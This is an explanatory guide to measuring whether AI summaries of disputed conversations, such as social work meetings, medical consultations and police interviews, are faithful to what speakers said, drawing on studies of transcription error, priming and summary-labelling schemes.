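# How to Measure Whether an AI Summary of a Disputed Conversation Is Faithful

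## What makes a summary of a disputed conversation faithful

A summary of a conversation is faithful when it matches what the speakers said, whether or not what they said is true. This is easy for most conversations. If two colleagues agree on a date, for example, the summary only has to give the right date. It is harder when the speakers disagree about the facts, or when one of them makes a remark that reasonable listeners understand differently. Any such disputed fact or ambiguous remark is a contested point, and a summary can mislead readers about it even without inventing anything.

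Several public services now use AI to summarise such conversations, and most of the people who read the summaries were not present. In medicine the usual tool is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the written note. A research review covered by Medical Economics (2026) found that scribes are widely used in Britain and the United States, and England's National Health Service has approved 19 suppliers, according to Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?*. Mental health staff at Kaiser, an American health provider, want more safeguards on a tool that records appointments, CapRadio reported in *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). In British social care, 85 local authorities use AI transcription, according to CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. The Home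 Office, Britain's interior ministry, gives asylum decision-makers AI summaries of interview transcripts; Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) dates the full rollout to April 2026. A Home Office minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that decision-makers must still read all the evidence. Family judges see AI output indirectly, in court documents. Harker (2026), in *Improving children's lives*, told a family justice conference that these documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use transcription tools.

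### An invented handover meeting

In this invented example, a social worker meets two separated parents, Dana and Luis. Dana says, "You left him on the step for an hour" (turn 1). Luis answers, "Ten minutes. And I said sorry" (turn 2). Dana replies, "You said 'fine, sorry'" (turn 3). Luis then says, "I can't do this any more" (turn 4). The worker asks, "The handovers?" (turn 5), and Luis says, "All of it" (turn 6). Dana says, "He gets like this when he drinks" (turn 7), and Luis replies, "I haven't had a drink since March" (turn 8). The worker closes the meeting by saying, "I'll ring you both on Thursday" (turn 9).

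The AI summary reads:

> Luis left the child on the step for an hour and apologised. He finds the handovers too much. Dana is worried about his drinking. The worker will ring both parents on Thursday.

The summary is fluent, keeps the order of the meeting, and gets the action point right. It also cuts 50 words to 32. A manager who checked it against the transcript could trace almost every phrase to a speaker's turn.

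| Words in the summary | Where they come from | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "left the child on the step for an hour" | Turn 1 (Dana) | Dana's allegation stands as a fact; Luis's "ten minutes" is missing |
| "and apologised" | Turn 2 (Luis) | Dana's version of the apology, in turn 3, is missing |
| "finds the handovers too much" | Turns 4 to 6; "handovers" is the worker's word | "All of it" has shrunk to the one thing the worker named |
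| "is worried about his drinking" | Turn 7 (Dana) | Luis's denial is missing; the phrase takes the drinking for granted |
| "will ring both parents on Thursday" | Turn 9 (worker) | Nothing |

The sentence about drinking contains the least obvious error. The phrase "his drinking" presupposes that Luis drinks, which he denied, but this is easy to miss because the sentence attributes the worry to Dana. The error in the sentence about handovers may be the most serious. A man who says he can't do this any more, and then that he means "all of it", may be talking about a custody arrangement or about his life, and the summary gives its reader no reason to ask which he meant.

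### Faithfulness and truth

An evaluator can judge whether the summary is faithful without knowing how long the boy stood on the step, which nobody can tell from this dialogue. If a neighbour's doorbell camera later showed that he stood there for a full hour, the summary's first sentence would be right about the hour but still unfaithful, because at the meeting one parent said an hour and the other said ten minutes. "Dana said that Luis left the child on the step for an hour" would be faithful even if Dana had made the hour up.

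*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) separates content that the source article does not support from content that is wrong about the world. Annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC news articles. In one example, the summary dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct, although the article gave no year. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they improved the summary, but found that over 90% of the unsupported material from outside the articles was wrong.

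Their tolerance suits a reader who wants to know about an election, but not one who wants to know what two parents told a social worker. If the system added an accurate detail from a case file, such as Luis's past drink-driving conviction, the reader would assume that somebody had mentioned it at the meeting.

The usual formal definition also fails when speakers disagree. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) count a summary sentence *s* as supported when the source document *D* logically implies it (*D* ⊨ *s*) and as contradicting when *D* implies its negation (*D* ⊨ ¬*s*). They sensibly removed self-contradictory documents from their test set, because every sentence would get both labels on such documents. The handover meeting is self-contradictory if an evaluator reads each turn as a statement about the world. *D* then contains both "an hour" and "ten minutes",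 so it implies that Luis left the boy for an hour and also that he did not. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so every summary would count as supported.

The solution is to read each turn as a record that someone said something. *D* then contains "Dana said an hour" and "Luis said ten minutes", which are compatible, and neither implies anything about how long the boy waited. The source record (the audio, video or transcript against which an evaluator checks the summary) can support an attributed claim, which is a statement that the summary presents as what a named speaker said and not as a fact about the world.

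Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL-SUMMER*, call the loss of attribution "viewpoint distortion" and found it in 20.8% of 192 summaries of chats between a person and an AI assistant. They regard it as a subjective error that is acceptable in low-stakes conversations but a problem in high-stakes ones. That seems right. Read strictly, their definition would also cover "The worker will ring both parents on Thursday", since the worker only said so, but that sentence seems unlikely to hurt anyone. On a contested point, though, leaving out the attribution removes most of the meaning.

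Family courts draw a similar distinction. In *Re A (A Child)*, Munby (2015), then the senior family judge in England and Wales, criticised a council for proposing findings in the form "X reports that he did Y". The council had to allege that he did Y, and the report was only evidence for that allegation. A note of a meeting is also evidence, so "Dana said" belongs in it, and a summary that omits those words presents her claim as a finding. Munby also complained of hearings in which every witness depended on the "assumed accuracy" of the council's files. Community Care's *Parents increasingly making covert recordings of social workers for court* lists disagreement with the written notes among parents' reasons for recording secretly.

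### Commission errors, omissions and slant

Ramnath and colleagues call a summary faithful if it contains no invented material, and they treat missing material as a matter of completeness. This definition is too narrow for disputed conversations. Omitting Luis's denial changes the meaning of the sentence about drinking, even if its wording stays the same. Faithfulness has to cover omissions and slant as well as errors.

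A summary makes a commission error when it adds or alters something without support from the conversation. Some additions are serious. Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* describes a social work summary that attributed suicidal thoughts to a person who had expressed none. The errors in the handover summary are alterations of things people did say. *Averaging Bias* (2026) sets a strict test that catches them: a sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. "Luis left the child on the step for an hour and apologised" fails because the source does not support "an hour", whatever the evaluator decides about the apology.

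An omission is anything missing from the summary that the conversation established and that matters to the reader. The meeting established that Dana alleged Luis drinks and that he denied it, but not whether he does. Deciding what matters to the reader is the difficult part. When Ramnath and colleagues counted any missing detail, 73.4% of their summaries were incomplete; when they counted only turns that went entirely unmentioned, 29.7% were. They left intermediate standards to work in particular fields, reasoning that what a summary must include depends on its user. A judge deciding where the boy lives needs to know about Luis's denial, but a clerk booking Thursday's calls probably does not.

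Slant is a tilt towards one speaker's account or one reading, and it comes from selection, wording or emphasis. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example from news. A journalist's summary reported a study's finding that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been on sale in South Africa as burgers and sausages. A system's summary of the same article described the country as hit by "a growing scandal". Both summaries can fit the facts, but the second includes a judgement. In the handover summary, the slant comes mainly from selection. The summary omits Luis's ten minutes and his denial, which favours Dana's account, but it also omits "fine, sorry", which favours Luis's. An evaluator has to weigh these omissions together, because no single sentence will show which way the whole summary leans.

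### Four sources of contested meaning

The plainest source of dispute is conflicting accounts. One speaker says the boy waited an hour, and the other says ten minutes. One says Luis drinks, and the other says he hasn't since March. Both speakers are clear, and outside evidence could in principle settle who is right. Until it does, a faithful summary includes both accounts and attributes each to its speaker.

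Ambiguous wording is different. A doorbell camera could not settle what Luis meant by "all of it", and a reader of the note can't ask him, as the worker could have. Ding and colleagues meet the same difficulty in the summaries they label. In one sentence from their data, a factory is relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which the source supports if 2007 dates the protests but not if it dates the move. They record the label for each reading. A summary can come closest to this by keeping the speaker's words: Luis said he could not do this any more; when the worker asked whether he meant the handovers, he said "all of it". That takes 23 words, compared with six in the AI summary. It also avoids the opposite error of writing that Luis expressed suicidal thoughts, which he did not clearly do.

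Dana's "You said 'fine, sorry'" is a complaint about tone. She agrees that Luis said "sorry" but presumably means that he said it grudgingly. Tone, like distress, is hard to preserve in writing. According to Rice University, Kirsten Ostherr, Eivind Engebretsen and Angela Woods argue in *The Lancet* that AI-written notes can strip out a patient's emotional tone and hesitancy. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, asks whether note-taking will come to cover only spoken information, without silences or body language. If Luis paused for ten seconds before "all of it" and the transcript doesn't record the pause, checking the summary against the transcript can't show that the summary omitted it.

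Dana and Luis may also be speaking strategically. They are opponents talking in front of someone whose notes may reach a court, so each has a reason to choose words for their effect. Turn 7 may be honest worry, a move in the dispute, or both, and turn 8 is just as hard to interpret. *Controlled Attribute-Specific Summarization of Interrogative Dialogues* (2026) scores summaries of interrogations partly on whether they capture deceptive elements such as lies. Faithfulness to the conversation is not enough to identify a lie. A summary can faithfully report that a suspect gave two different times, or that the officer called the suspect a liar. But "The suspect lied" is a judgement about truth, and if nobody in the conversation made it, including it is a commission error even if it is correct.

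### Why "stick to what was said" does not settle it

Any summary leaves things out, and the choice of what to keep can cause much of the distortion by itself. Instructing a summariser to add nothing and use only the speakers' words would prevent some commission errors, but it would not prevent distortion from selection.

A summary of the handover meeting could consist entirely of accurate quotations and still mislead. Dana: "You left him on the step for an hour." Luis: "And I said sorry," and "I can't do this any more." Dana: "He gets like this when he drinks." The worker: "I'll ring you both on Thursday." These 32 words of speech match the length of the AI summary, and every quotation is genuine and correctly attributed. This version improves on the AI summary by presenting the allegation as Dana's words instead of as fact. But it still omits Luis's ten minutes and his denial, and "And I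 said sorry" now looks like an admission of the full hour.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often news summaries made of copied passages mislead. They collected 1,600 such summaries from 16 systems and asked people to mark anything misleading. At least one problem was found in 30.3% of them. The most common, at 15.4%, was a word such as "he" or "that" separated from what it referred to, as "all of it" would be without the worker's question. In 4.9%, the references and connecting words were correct but the summary still left a wrong impression. The systems are old and news articles are not disputes, so the percentages should not be applied to social work. The underlying difficulty does apply, because even exact copying requires choosing what to include.

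A summary can also be wrong when it relies on something a speaker said but then retracted. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation, from a preprint by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, in which the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then settled on a wrist brace. One scribe's note recorded that the splint had been applied. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* quotes Ostherr, Engebretsen and Woods, who see the scribe as more like another clinician in the room, exercising judgement and making selections, than a stenographer.

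Making a summary longer helps only up to a point, because only the full transcript is certain to leave nothing out, and the reader doesn't have time for that. An evaluator therefore needs a rule for what the summary must preserve. For a disputed conversation, a reasonable minimum is that a summary that includes one side of a contested point also includes the other, and that it keeps the speaker's exact words where they are ambiguous and may bear on someone's safety.

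### The order of the steps

The evaluator first establishes an accurate transcript. If Dana said "You said 'fine, sorry'" in turn 3 but the transcript has "You said 'I'm sorry'", every later check will use the wrong words. The evaluator then chooses the labels, before anyone scores a summary. The labels must cover sentences like "He finds the handovers too much", which are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

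Once the record and the labels are in place, the evaluator checks each sentence of the summary for commission errors. To find omissions, the evaluator starts from the conversation and compares it with the summary, because nothing in the summary's four sentences would prompt a search for turn 8. The evaluator assesses slant last, because they need to see the errors and omissions together to tell whether they favour one parent.

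Human raters then repeat the judgements independently. If they disagree about "all of it", what Luis said may be ambiguous, and averaging their ratings would hide that. The last step is to audit a deployed system by applying the same checks to real notes from clinics, police forces, asylum offices and social work departments, sometimes when the recording is no longer available.

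## Fixing the record the summary is checked against

To check the handover summary, an evaluator needs a record of the meeting that does not come from the summariser. This may be a video, an audio recording, a transcript, or only a note the worker wrote afterwards. Each captures less of the meeting than the one before, and the missing parts are often what Dana and Luis would argue about.

| Record | What it keeps | What it loses |
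|---|---|---|
| Video | Words, tone, pauses, gesture and usually who is speaking | Anything outside the frame |
| Audio | Words, tone, pauses and overlapping speech | Gesture and expression; sometimes who is speaking |
| Verbatim transcript | Words, in a form that readers can search and cite | Tone; also pauses and overlap, unless the transcriber marks them |
| Reference summary (a person's summary, used as the standard for scoring others) | Whatever its writer thought mattered | Everything else, including most of the exact wording |

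Most evaluators will want a transcript, because it lets two people discuss turn 8 without replaying the meeting, but they need to know what it leaves out. If Luis nodded when the worker asked "The handovers?" and only then said "All of it", the nod would change how a listener understood his answer, and only video would show it. Audio would at least preserve a long silence or the sarcasm in "fine, sorry".

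### Readers and listeners judge speakers differently

The best evidence comes from police interviews. Police in England and Wales must record their interviews with suspects, and staff at each force then type up a written version, which courts rely on heavily in place of the audio. In *For the Record*, Deamer, Richardson and colleagues gave 60 adults three minutes of an interview from a British murder inquiry. Half heard the audio, and the other half read a careful transcript that marked pauses, stress, overlapping speech and sniffing.

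The readers rated the woman as more anxious, agitated, aggressive and defensive than the listeners did, and as less cooperative. They were also more likely to think her account was untrue. The groups did not differ significantly on her credibility, the plausibility of her story or whether she should be found guilty. The finding about whether her account was true is weak, because it only just reached significance (p = 0.045) and was one of 23 comparisons among 60 contacts of the researchers. But every significant difference in how people saw her manner was unfavourable to her among the readers. One reader remarked, "I'm told she's emotional and crying at various points." A reader has to decide whether to trust the transcriber's judgement of the emotion.

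Adding detail to a transcript about how people spoke brings readers' judgments closer to listeners' only some of the time. Tompkinson and Haworth (2024), in *The effect of linguistic detail in police interview transcripts*, ran two experiments with 150 people each, using two clips from one mock interview. Participants heard the audio, read a plain transcript, or read one that marked pauses, emphasis, overlap, whispering and laughter. With the first clip, readers of the plain transcript agreed with the listeners on nine traits, including sincerity, credibility and nervousness, while readers of the detailed one judged the man more harshly. With the second clip, the detail brought readers' judgments closer to the listeners' on several traits, such as how aggressive and agitated he seemed.

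Pauses may explain the difference. In the first clip, none of the man's pauses lasted longer than two seconds. Readers of the detailed transcript mentioned pausing 39 times when they explained their judgements, while listeners mentioned it seven times. The second clip had pauses of 2.9, 5.8 and 7.9 seconds, and the two groups mentioned pausing about equally often (37 and 34 times). Listeners seem to ignore short pauses that look significant on paper. A sensible rule is therefore to mark the pauses that a listener would notice, with their length, and leave out the rest. For example, if Luis was silent for ten seconds before "All of it", the transcript should show it. One mock interview is weak evidence for a general rule, but this rule is easy to follow.

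An evaluator should also check that a document called a transcript is a verbatim record. Tompkinson and Haworth report that some police forces in England and Wales produce records that are part verbatim and part summary. The typists have no routine training in linguistics, and no national guidance covers how they should set out a record. *Understanding the role of transcription in evidential consistency of police interview records* (Richardson, Hamann and colleagues, 2025), a study of 29 recorded interviews, notes that institutions pay little attention to what happens when speech becomes a written record. An evaluator who checks an AI summary against the summarised parts of a record is comparing two summaries, and cannot tell which one left something out.

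### Reference summaries have errors of their own

Many evaluations score an AI summary against one written by a professional rather than against the transcript. This is quick, and it seems safe when the professional was present. While building a benchmark for omissions, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using two public collections of simulated medical consultations. PriMock57 contains British primary care consultations between clinicians and actors, and ACI-Bench contains American outpatient visits. Both include a reference note for each consultation.

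A language model, instructed not to penalise fair paraphrase, compared each usable note with its own transcript and listed every discrepancy. It graded a discrepancy as material if it could change how someone understood or managed the patient. All 53 PriMock57 notes and all 45 ACI-Bench notes had at least one material discrepancy.

| | PriMock57 (53 notes) | ACI-Bench (45 notes) |
|---|---|---|
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
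| Material discrepancies in total | 566 | 320 |
| Missing facts | 310 | 185 |
| Errors | 139 | 57 |
| Unsupported statements | 60 | 42 |
| Uncertainty turned into certainty | 57 | 36 |

The last row matters most for contested points. In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

These figures may be somewhat inflated, because one model did the auditing under a strict rule, PriMock57's notes are terse by design, and the researchers sell evaluation tools, which gives them an interest in showing that the usual standard is poor. Fox and colleagues acknowledge the first two points and agree that a concise note can properly leave out some of what was said. But even if missing facts aren't counted, about 4.8 material discrepancies per note remain in PriMock57 and 3.0 in ACI-Bench, so the notes are not a safe answer key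 unless the audit is badly wrong.

A flawed reference can make a faithful summary score lower than an unfaithful one. Suppose the social worker's own note of the handover meeting reads: "Luis left the child for an hour. He apologised. He finds handovers too much. Will ring both parents Thursday." An evaluator who uses this note as the reference breaks it into four claims and counts how many each summary reproduces. The AI summary reproduces all four and adds a claim about drinking. A faithful summary might make eight claims: Dana said an hour; Luis said ten minutes; he said he had apologised; Dana objected to how he did it; he said he could not do this any more and meant "all of it"; Dana said he drinks; he denied it; the worker will ring on Thursday. This summary clearly matches only two of the reference's claims, the apology and the phone call.

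| | Share of the reference's claims that it reproduces | Share of its own claims that the reference supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Faithful summary | 2 of 4 | 2 of 8 |

The misleading summary scores higher on both measures. Random errors in the references would tend to cancel out over hundreds of meetings, but these errors would not, because a hurried person and a summarising system are likely to take the same shortcuts, such as dropping the denial or turning "I think" into a fact. A system could therefore get a perfect score by copying human habits exactly.

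Reference notes cannot establish what anybody said, but they are still evidence of what a professional thought worth recording, which helps an evaluator decide what matters to the reader.

### When the transcript has the wrong words

A transcript used to check summaries needs its own accuracy tested, and the usual measure of accuracy can be misleading. American court reporters must be certified as 95% or 98% accurate, depending on the certifying body. In *Testifying While Black*, Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues (2019) tested whether working court reporters in Philadelphia reached that level when transcribing African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

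Two of the researchers, Jones and Kalbfeld, describe the experiment in a blog post also titled *Testifying While Black*. They recruited 27 reporters, a third of the city's official pool. Nine native speakers of the dialect had recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice, had ten seconds to type it, and then paraphrased it in "classroom English". They said the audio was better than what they were used to in court.

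On average, the reporters got 82.9% of the words right but only 59.5% of the sentences. In 31% of sentences, the errors changed who, what, when or where. One reporter heard "he don't be in that neighborhood", meaning he isn't usually there, and typed "We going to be in this neighborhood". The reporters did even worse at paraphrasing. The post lists 33% of paraphrases as correct in one place and 77% as wrong in another, so between 23% and 33% were correct. Some reporters typed every word of a sentence correctly but misunderstood it, and a few made transcription errors in sentences they had understood. Black reporters did not do significantly better than white ones.

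The researchers chose sentences that contained the dialect's distinctive grammar, and the reporters heard them without the surrounding conversation, which would have helped, so these percentages are not error rates for real trials. The gap between accuracy by word and accuracy by sentence does carry over to real trials. Suppose a transcript of the handover meeting is perfect except that turn 8 reads "I have had a drink since March" instead of "I haven't". With one wrong word in 50, the transcript is 98% accurate and would meet the stricter of the two certification standards. But the error turns Luis's denial into a confession, and an AI summary that correctly reported the denial would look wrong when checked against the transcript.

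Even when a transcript has the right words, their meaning can be disputed. In *State v. Demesme* (2017), a suspect in Louisiana asked the police for what the transcript spelled as "a lawyer dog". Police in the United States must stop questioning a suspect who clearly asks for a lawyer. The state's supreme court declined to review the case, and a justice who wrote separately called the reference to a "lawyer dog" ambiguous. Jones and Kalbfeld read the words as "I want a lawyer, dawg", with "dawg" as a form of address, and it is hard to imagine that he meant anything else. The missing comma may not have been the only reason, since he made the request conditional on the officers thinking he did it. Still, a typist's spelling and punctuation became part of an argument about whether he had claimed a constitutional right. Punctuation in a transcript is always an interpretation, and the evaluator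 needs the audio to check it.

### Listeners hear what a draft suggests

Going back to the audio does not always help, because people who have already read a transcript tend to hear its words. Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, showed this with a minute of very poor covert recording from an Australian murder trial. Earlier research had found that the police transcript was wrong to include the phrase "At the start we made a pact", which played a crucial part in the guilty verdict.

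Fraser first asked 76 native English speakers to write down what they heard in the recording, with no hints. Nobody wrote anything like the police phrase. She then randomly assigned 39 of them to find the police phrase and the other 37 to find "Adelaide bank account", which she had made up because it vaguely fitted some of the sounds. Only one of the 76 had written that full phrase in the first round, though another 19 had written "bank account".

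Of the 37 people who saw the invented phrase, 25 said they definitely heard it and 12 thought they did. When invited to transcribe the recording again, 24 of the 30 who tried wrote the invented phrase in full. The police phrase fitted the sounds much less well, yet six people said they definitely heard it and five more thought they did. The suggestion also affected how people transcribed other parts of the recording. In an unrelated section, 37% of those who had seen the invented phrase now wrote "bank", compared with 3% of all listeners at the start.

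This result should worry anyone who relies on agreement between raters. An agreement statistic for those 37 people would have shown perfect agreement, even though Fraser had invented the words they agreed on.

Lawyers' answer to this kind of evidence is that both sides review the transcript and the judge listens personally. Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, argue that this safeguard fails because it depends on people feeling confident about what they hear. They used a recording from the case of David Bain, a New Zealander who telephoned for help in 1994 after finding his family dead and was later convicted of killing them. Before his retrial in 2009, a police officer digitising the call thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that he had misheard. The court had the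 section cut from the recording, and the jury acquitted Bain.

Fraser and Kinoshita played 15 seconds of the call to 50 students three times. The first time, the students were given no suggestion, and nobody heard the officer's phrase. They then listened once with the officer's phrase as a suggestion and once with "I can't breathe", and half of them got the two suggestions in the opposite order. About half of each group accepted the officer's phrase when it was suggested, most of them with confidence, and many had been just as confident of something else a few minutes earlier. "I can't breathe" was more plausible, and about a third had heard it unprompted. When it was suggested first, 84% accepted it, but only 68% did after the officer's phrase, so presenting a second version does not fully undo the effect of the first.

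Both experiments used speech that was very hard to make out, so the effect should be much weaker in a quiet consulting room. Neither involved an AI transcript, but people usually correct one by reading it while listening to the recording, which is how Fraser's listeners came to hear the bank account. This catches mistakes efficiently where the speech is clear, but a reviewer's approval of a mumbled passage is very little evidence that the transcript is right.

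### Speech recognition that invents or tidies

Software may invent text for an unclear passage where a human transcriber might leave a gap. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in *Careless Whisper* that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, had added whole phrases or sentences that nobody spoke in about 1% of the recordings they tested. It did so more often for people whose speech contained longer silences. Speech recognition has changed since then, so the 1% figure is out of date. The connection with silence is still worth testing in any current product, because people in distress often pause and the invented text reads as fluently as the rest.

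In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) played four simulated consultations to six AI scribes, adding background noise, interruptions and third voices to some versions. They compared the output with a verbatim transcript, case notes and physicians' notes. Extra speakers and side conversations made both transcripts and notes less accurate, and no scribe was consistently free of errors. Some scribes produced excellent notes from slightly flawed transcripts, and others did the reverse, so the quality of a transcript is a poor guide to the quality of the note.

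So a product's own transcript should not be the source record for judging its notes. If the software wrongly transcribes "I have had a drink since March" and the summary repeats it, the summary passes because it matches the transcript. Only an independent transcript or the audio would expose the error. An evaluator who has only the product's transcript can test the summarising step but not the whole product.

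Models that check notes can make the same kind of mistake. Before building their benchmark, Fox and colleagues had a language model extract a list of established facts from each transcript. PriMock57's transcripts come from real recordings and contain garbled speech recognition. On the first attempt, 19 of the 57 lists (33%) still had material problems after a round of correction, compared with 6% for ACI-Bench. One cause was that the model turned garbled passages into confidently stated facts. Fox and colleagues later found another cause. Each transcript began with a line giving the presenting complaint, which was taken from the actor's briefing card and did not always match the consultation.

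They fixed several problems in the instructions and added a rule that a garbled, ambiguous or contradicted turn could never be treated as a confident fact, and the failures fell to 13 of 57. Removing the briefing line reduced the failures to 11. They got down to four by deleting disputed items from lists that would otherwise have failed, so that last improvement partly reflects a more lenient test. The first two changes are easy to copy. In the handover example, the evaluator would remove any case summary printed above the transcript, so that a line such as "father: alcohol concerns" could not be mistaken for something said at the meeting.

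### When nobody kept the audio

Some evaluations cannot measure faithfulness. At Singapore General Hospital, nursing supervisors can dictate their investigations of falls and medication incidents to an AI scribe, which drafts a structured report and flags missing information. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (Teo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 of these reports with 75 that supervisors had written the usual way. Two reviewers, who did not know which reports were AI-assisted, scored the AI-assisted ones higher for completeness (13.6 points against 11.8) and writing quality (4.1 against 3.6 on a five-point scale).

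Teo and colleagues report that they decided in advance not to have reviewers score accuracy. The scribe processes speech as it arrives and keeps no audio, and the researchers had no other transcript, so nobody could compare a report with what the supervisor had dictated. This limits what the higher completeness score can mean, because a report gains points for naming a contributing factor whether the supervisor mentioned it or the software supplied it. Supervisors had to check and edit every draft, which should have caught some invented details, but the study could not count the ones they missed.

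Incident investigators can use other evidence, such as charts and witnesses. A meeting like Dana and Luis's may leave none, and the same problem arises with police reports when the software does not keep its first draft. Once the recording is gone, an evaluator can check whether a summary is consistent with itself and with any surviving transcript. This is worth doing, but the evaluator should report the result as agreement with the transcript, not faithfulness to the conversation.

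Audio of a therapy session or a custody dispute can do harm if it leaks, and some people will speak less freely if they know it is being kept. An organisation could keep only a random sample of recordings, for a fixed period and under restricted access, and delete each one after the evaluation. It should ask permission, but this will skew the sample, because the people with most to fear from a recording are probably the most likely to refuse. The evaluator should therefore report how many people refused and from what kinds of meeting.

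### A procedure for disputed passages

Most of the transcript needs only an ordinary check against the audio. Passages that are hard to hear or that bear on a contested point need more care. One person compares the draft transcript with the audio and lists the times of these passages. Someone who has not seen the draft must then transcribe them.

At least two listeners then separately write down what they hear, from the audio alone. They get the time of each passage but not the draft, the AI summary or the case file. Including some clear passages helps keep them from guessing which words are in dispute. Given what happened in Philadelphia, the listeners should be familiar with how the speakers talk, but they should know as little as possible about the case.

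Listeners also need to be able to say they heard no words. In the Bain experiment, 19 of the 50 students heard no words at first, but only seven still said so after one suggestion and six after two. A form that asks "What does he say here?" also encourages people to report words. The form should include "inaudible" and "no speech" as ordinary answers, and the transcript should mark these passages instead of giving a best guess.

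Where the listeners differ, the transcript keeps each reading. Suppose Dana's third turn is muffled:

| Source | Turn 3 |
|---|---|
| First listener | "You said 'fine, sorry'" |
| Second listener | "You said [inaudible] sorry" |
| AI draft | "You said 'I'm sorry'" |

A majority vote would be a mistake here, since two people can mishear in the same way and the draft is not independent evidence. If a court may rely on the words, a phonetician should examine the recording. Otherwise the evaluator scores the summary under each reading and reports both results, because the recording does not establish which reading is correct. If Dana said "fine, sorry", she was objecting to the apology, and a summary that says only that Luis apologised leaves out her objection. If she said "I'm sorry", she was confirming that he apologised, and the summary leaves nothing out.

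## Choosing labels for sentences that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong

The simplest scheme labels each sentence of a summary as supported or unsupported by the source record. This is enough for "The worker will ring both parents on Thursday", which matches turn 9, but it works badly for the rest of the handover summary. One rater finds the hour on the step in turn 1 and marks the first sentence supported. Another reads on to "Ten minutes" and marks the same sentence unsupported. Both have read the transcript correctly, but their labels alone don't show whether a rater was careless, the parents disagree or the wording is unclear.

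Even if the raters agreed, the labels would be little use because they wouldn't separate sentences that need different corrections. If both raters marked the first three sentences unsupported, those sentences would have the same label as a pure invention, such as "Luis has moved in with his sister". An editor would delete the invention, but "Luis left the child on the step for an hour" mostly needs the words "Dana said", and the sentence about the handovers needs Luis's own words.

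### The VeriGray labels

Ding and colleagues developed a finer scheme for their 2025 dataset, VeriGray. It compares each summary sentence *s* with the source document *D* and, if necessary, with outside knowledge *E*. Outside knowledge includes facts about the world but not knowledge of the language, which any reader needs to understand *D*. In the table, ⊨ means "logically implies", ⊭ means "does not logically imply", ¬ means "not", and *D* ∪ *E* is the document combined with outside knowledge.

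| Label | Definition | Example from the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, and *D* contains an equivalent of every event, relation and state in *s* | Article and summary both report the opening of a jet's black box in Moscow |
| Implicitly supported | *D* ⊨ *s*, but the reader has to work out some part of *s* | "This is not the first time", where the article only mentions an earlier case |
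| Contradicting | *D* ⊨ ¬*s* | The summary credits a fighter with his opponent's eighth title defence |
| Dependent on outside knowledge | *D* ⊭ *s*, but *D* ∪ *E* ⊨ *s* | The summary has Jack Nicklaus winning the Masters; the article mentions only green jackets |
| Fabricated | *D* ⊭ *s*, *D* ⊭ ¬*s* and *D* ∪ *E* ⊭ *s* | A golfer ties a record with his two holes-in-one; the record was for the whole field's five |
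| Ambiguous | Different readings of *s* or *D* lead to different labels | The factory that moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007" |

Annotators follow a decision tree. They first ask whether the sentence makes a factual claim, and set aside those that don't, such as "Would you like to learn more?" If the document implies the sentence, they choose between explicit and implicit support. If not, they ask whether the document contradicts it and whether outside knowledge would supply the missing support. Annotators go through the tree once for each plausible reading, and label the sentence "ambiguous" only when the readings lead to different labels.

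Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries in this way. They had to cite a web page for every sentence that depended on outside knowledge and write out their evidence and reasoning for every unfaithful one. The source explicitly supported 61% of the sentences and implicitly supported 13%. About 15% were unfaithful, most of them fabricated, and 9% depended on outside knowledge. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous.

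About 6% of the summary sentences written by GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, were unfaithful, and another 16% were either ambiguous or dependent on outside knowledge. With only two labels, its error rate could have been anywhere from 6% to 22%, depending on how raters labelled that 16%. The same uncertainty affects any error rate based on two labels.

In a meeting note, sentences that depend on outside knowledge should count as commission errors, as in the earlier example of the drink-driving conviction from the case file.

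### Labels for doubtful cases

VeriGray's passages come from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), an earlier dataset with a looser labeling scheme. Its 11 annotators marked suspect phrases in 660 summaries by ten models. They labeled a phrase "unwanted" if it was a clear error, and "benign" if it was clearly an addition but one that common sense, logic or world knowledge supported and a reader would accept or even welcome. They used "questionable" for phrases that different people would classify differently.

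Annotators agreed less when the benign and questionable labels were included. On a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.748 for the consistent and unwanted classes alone, 0.679 when benign cases were grouped with consistent ones, and 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class. All three scores were calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

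How the grey labels were counted also changed the models' ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of the ten models when only unwanted phrases counted against a summary, and joint seventh when benign and questionable phrases counted too. An evaluator comparing two AI scribes should therefore decide how to count grey cases before seeing any scores.

"Benign" is a poor label for a disputed conversation, because whether a sentence seems benign depends on which reader the annotator has in mind. The social worker's manager might welcome "Dana is worried about his drinking" as a helpful interpretation, but Luis would not. "Questionable" is also weak, because it shows that people disagree but not why.

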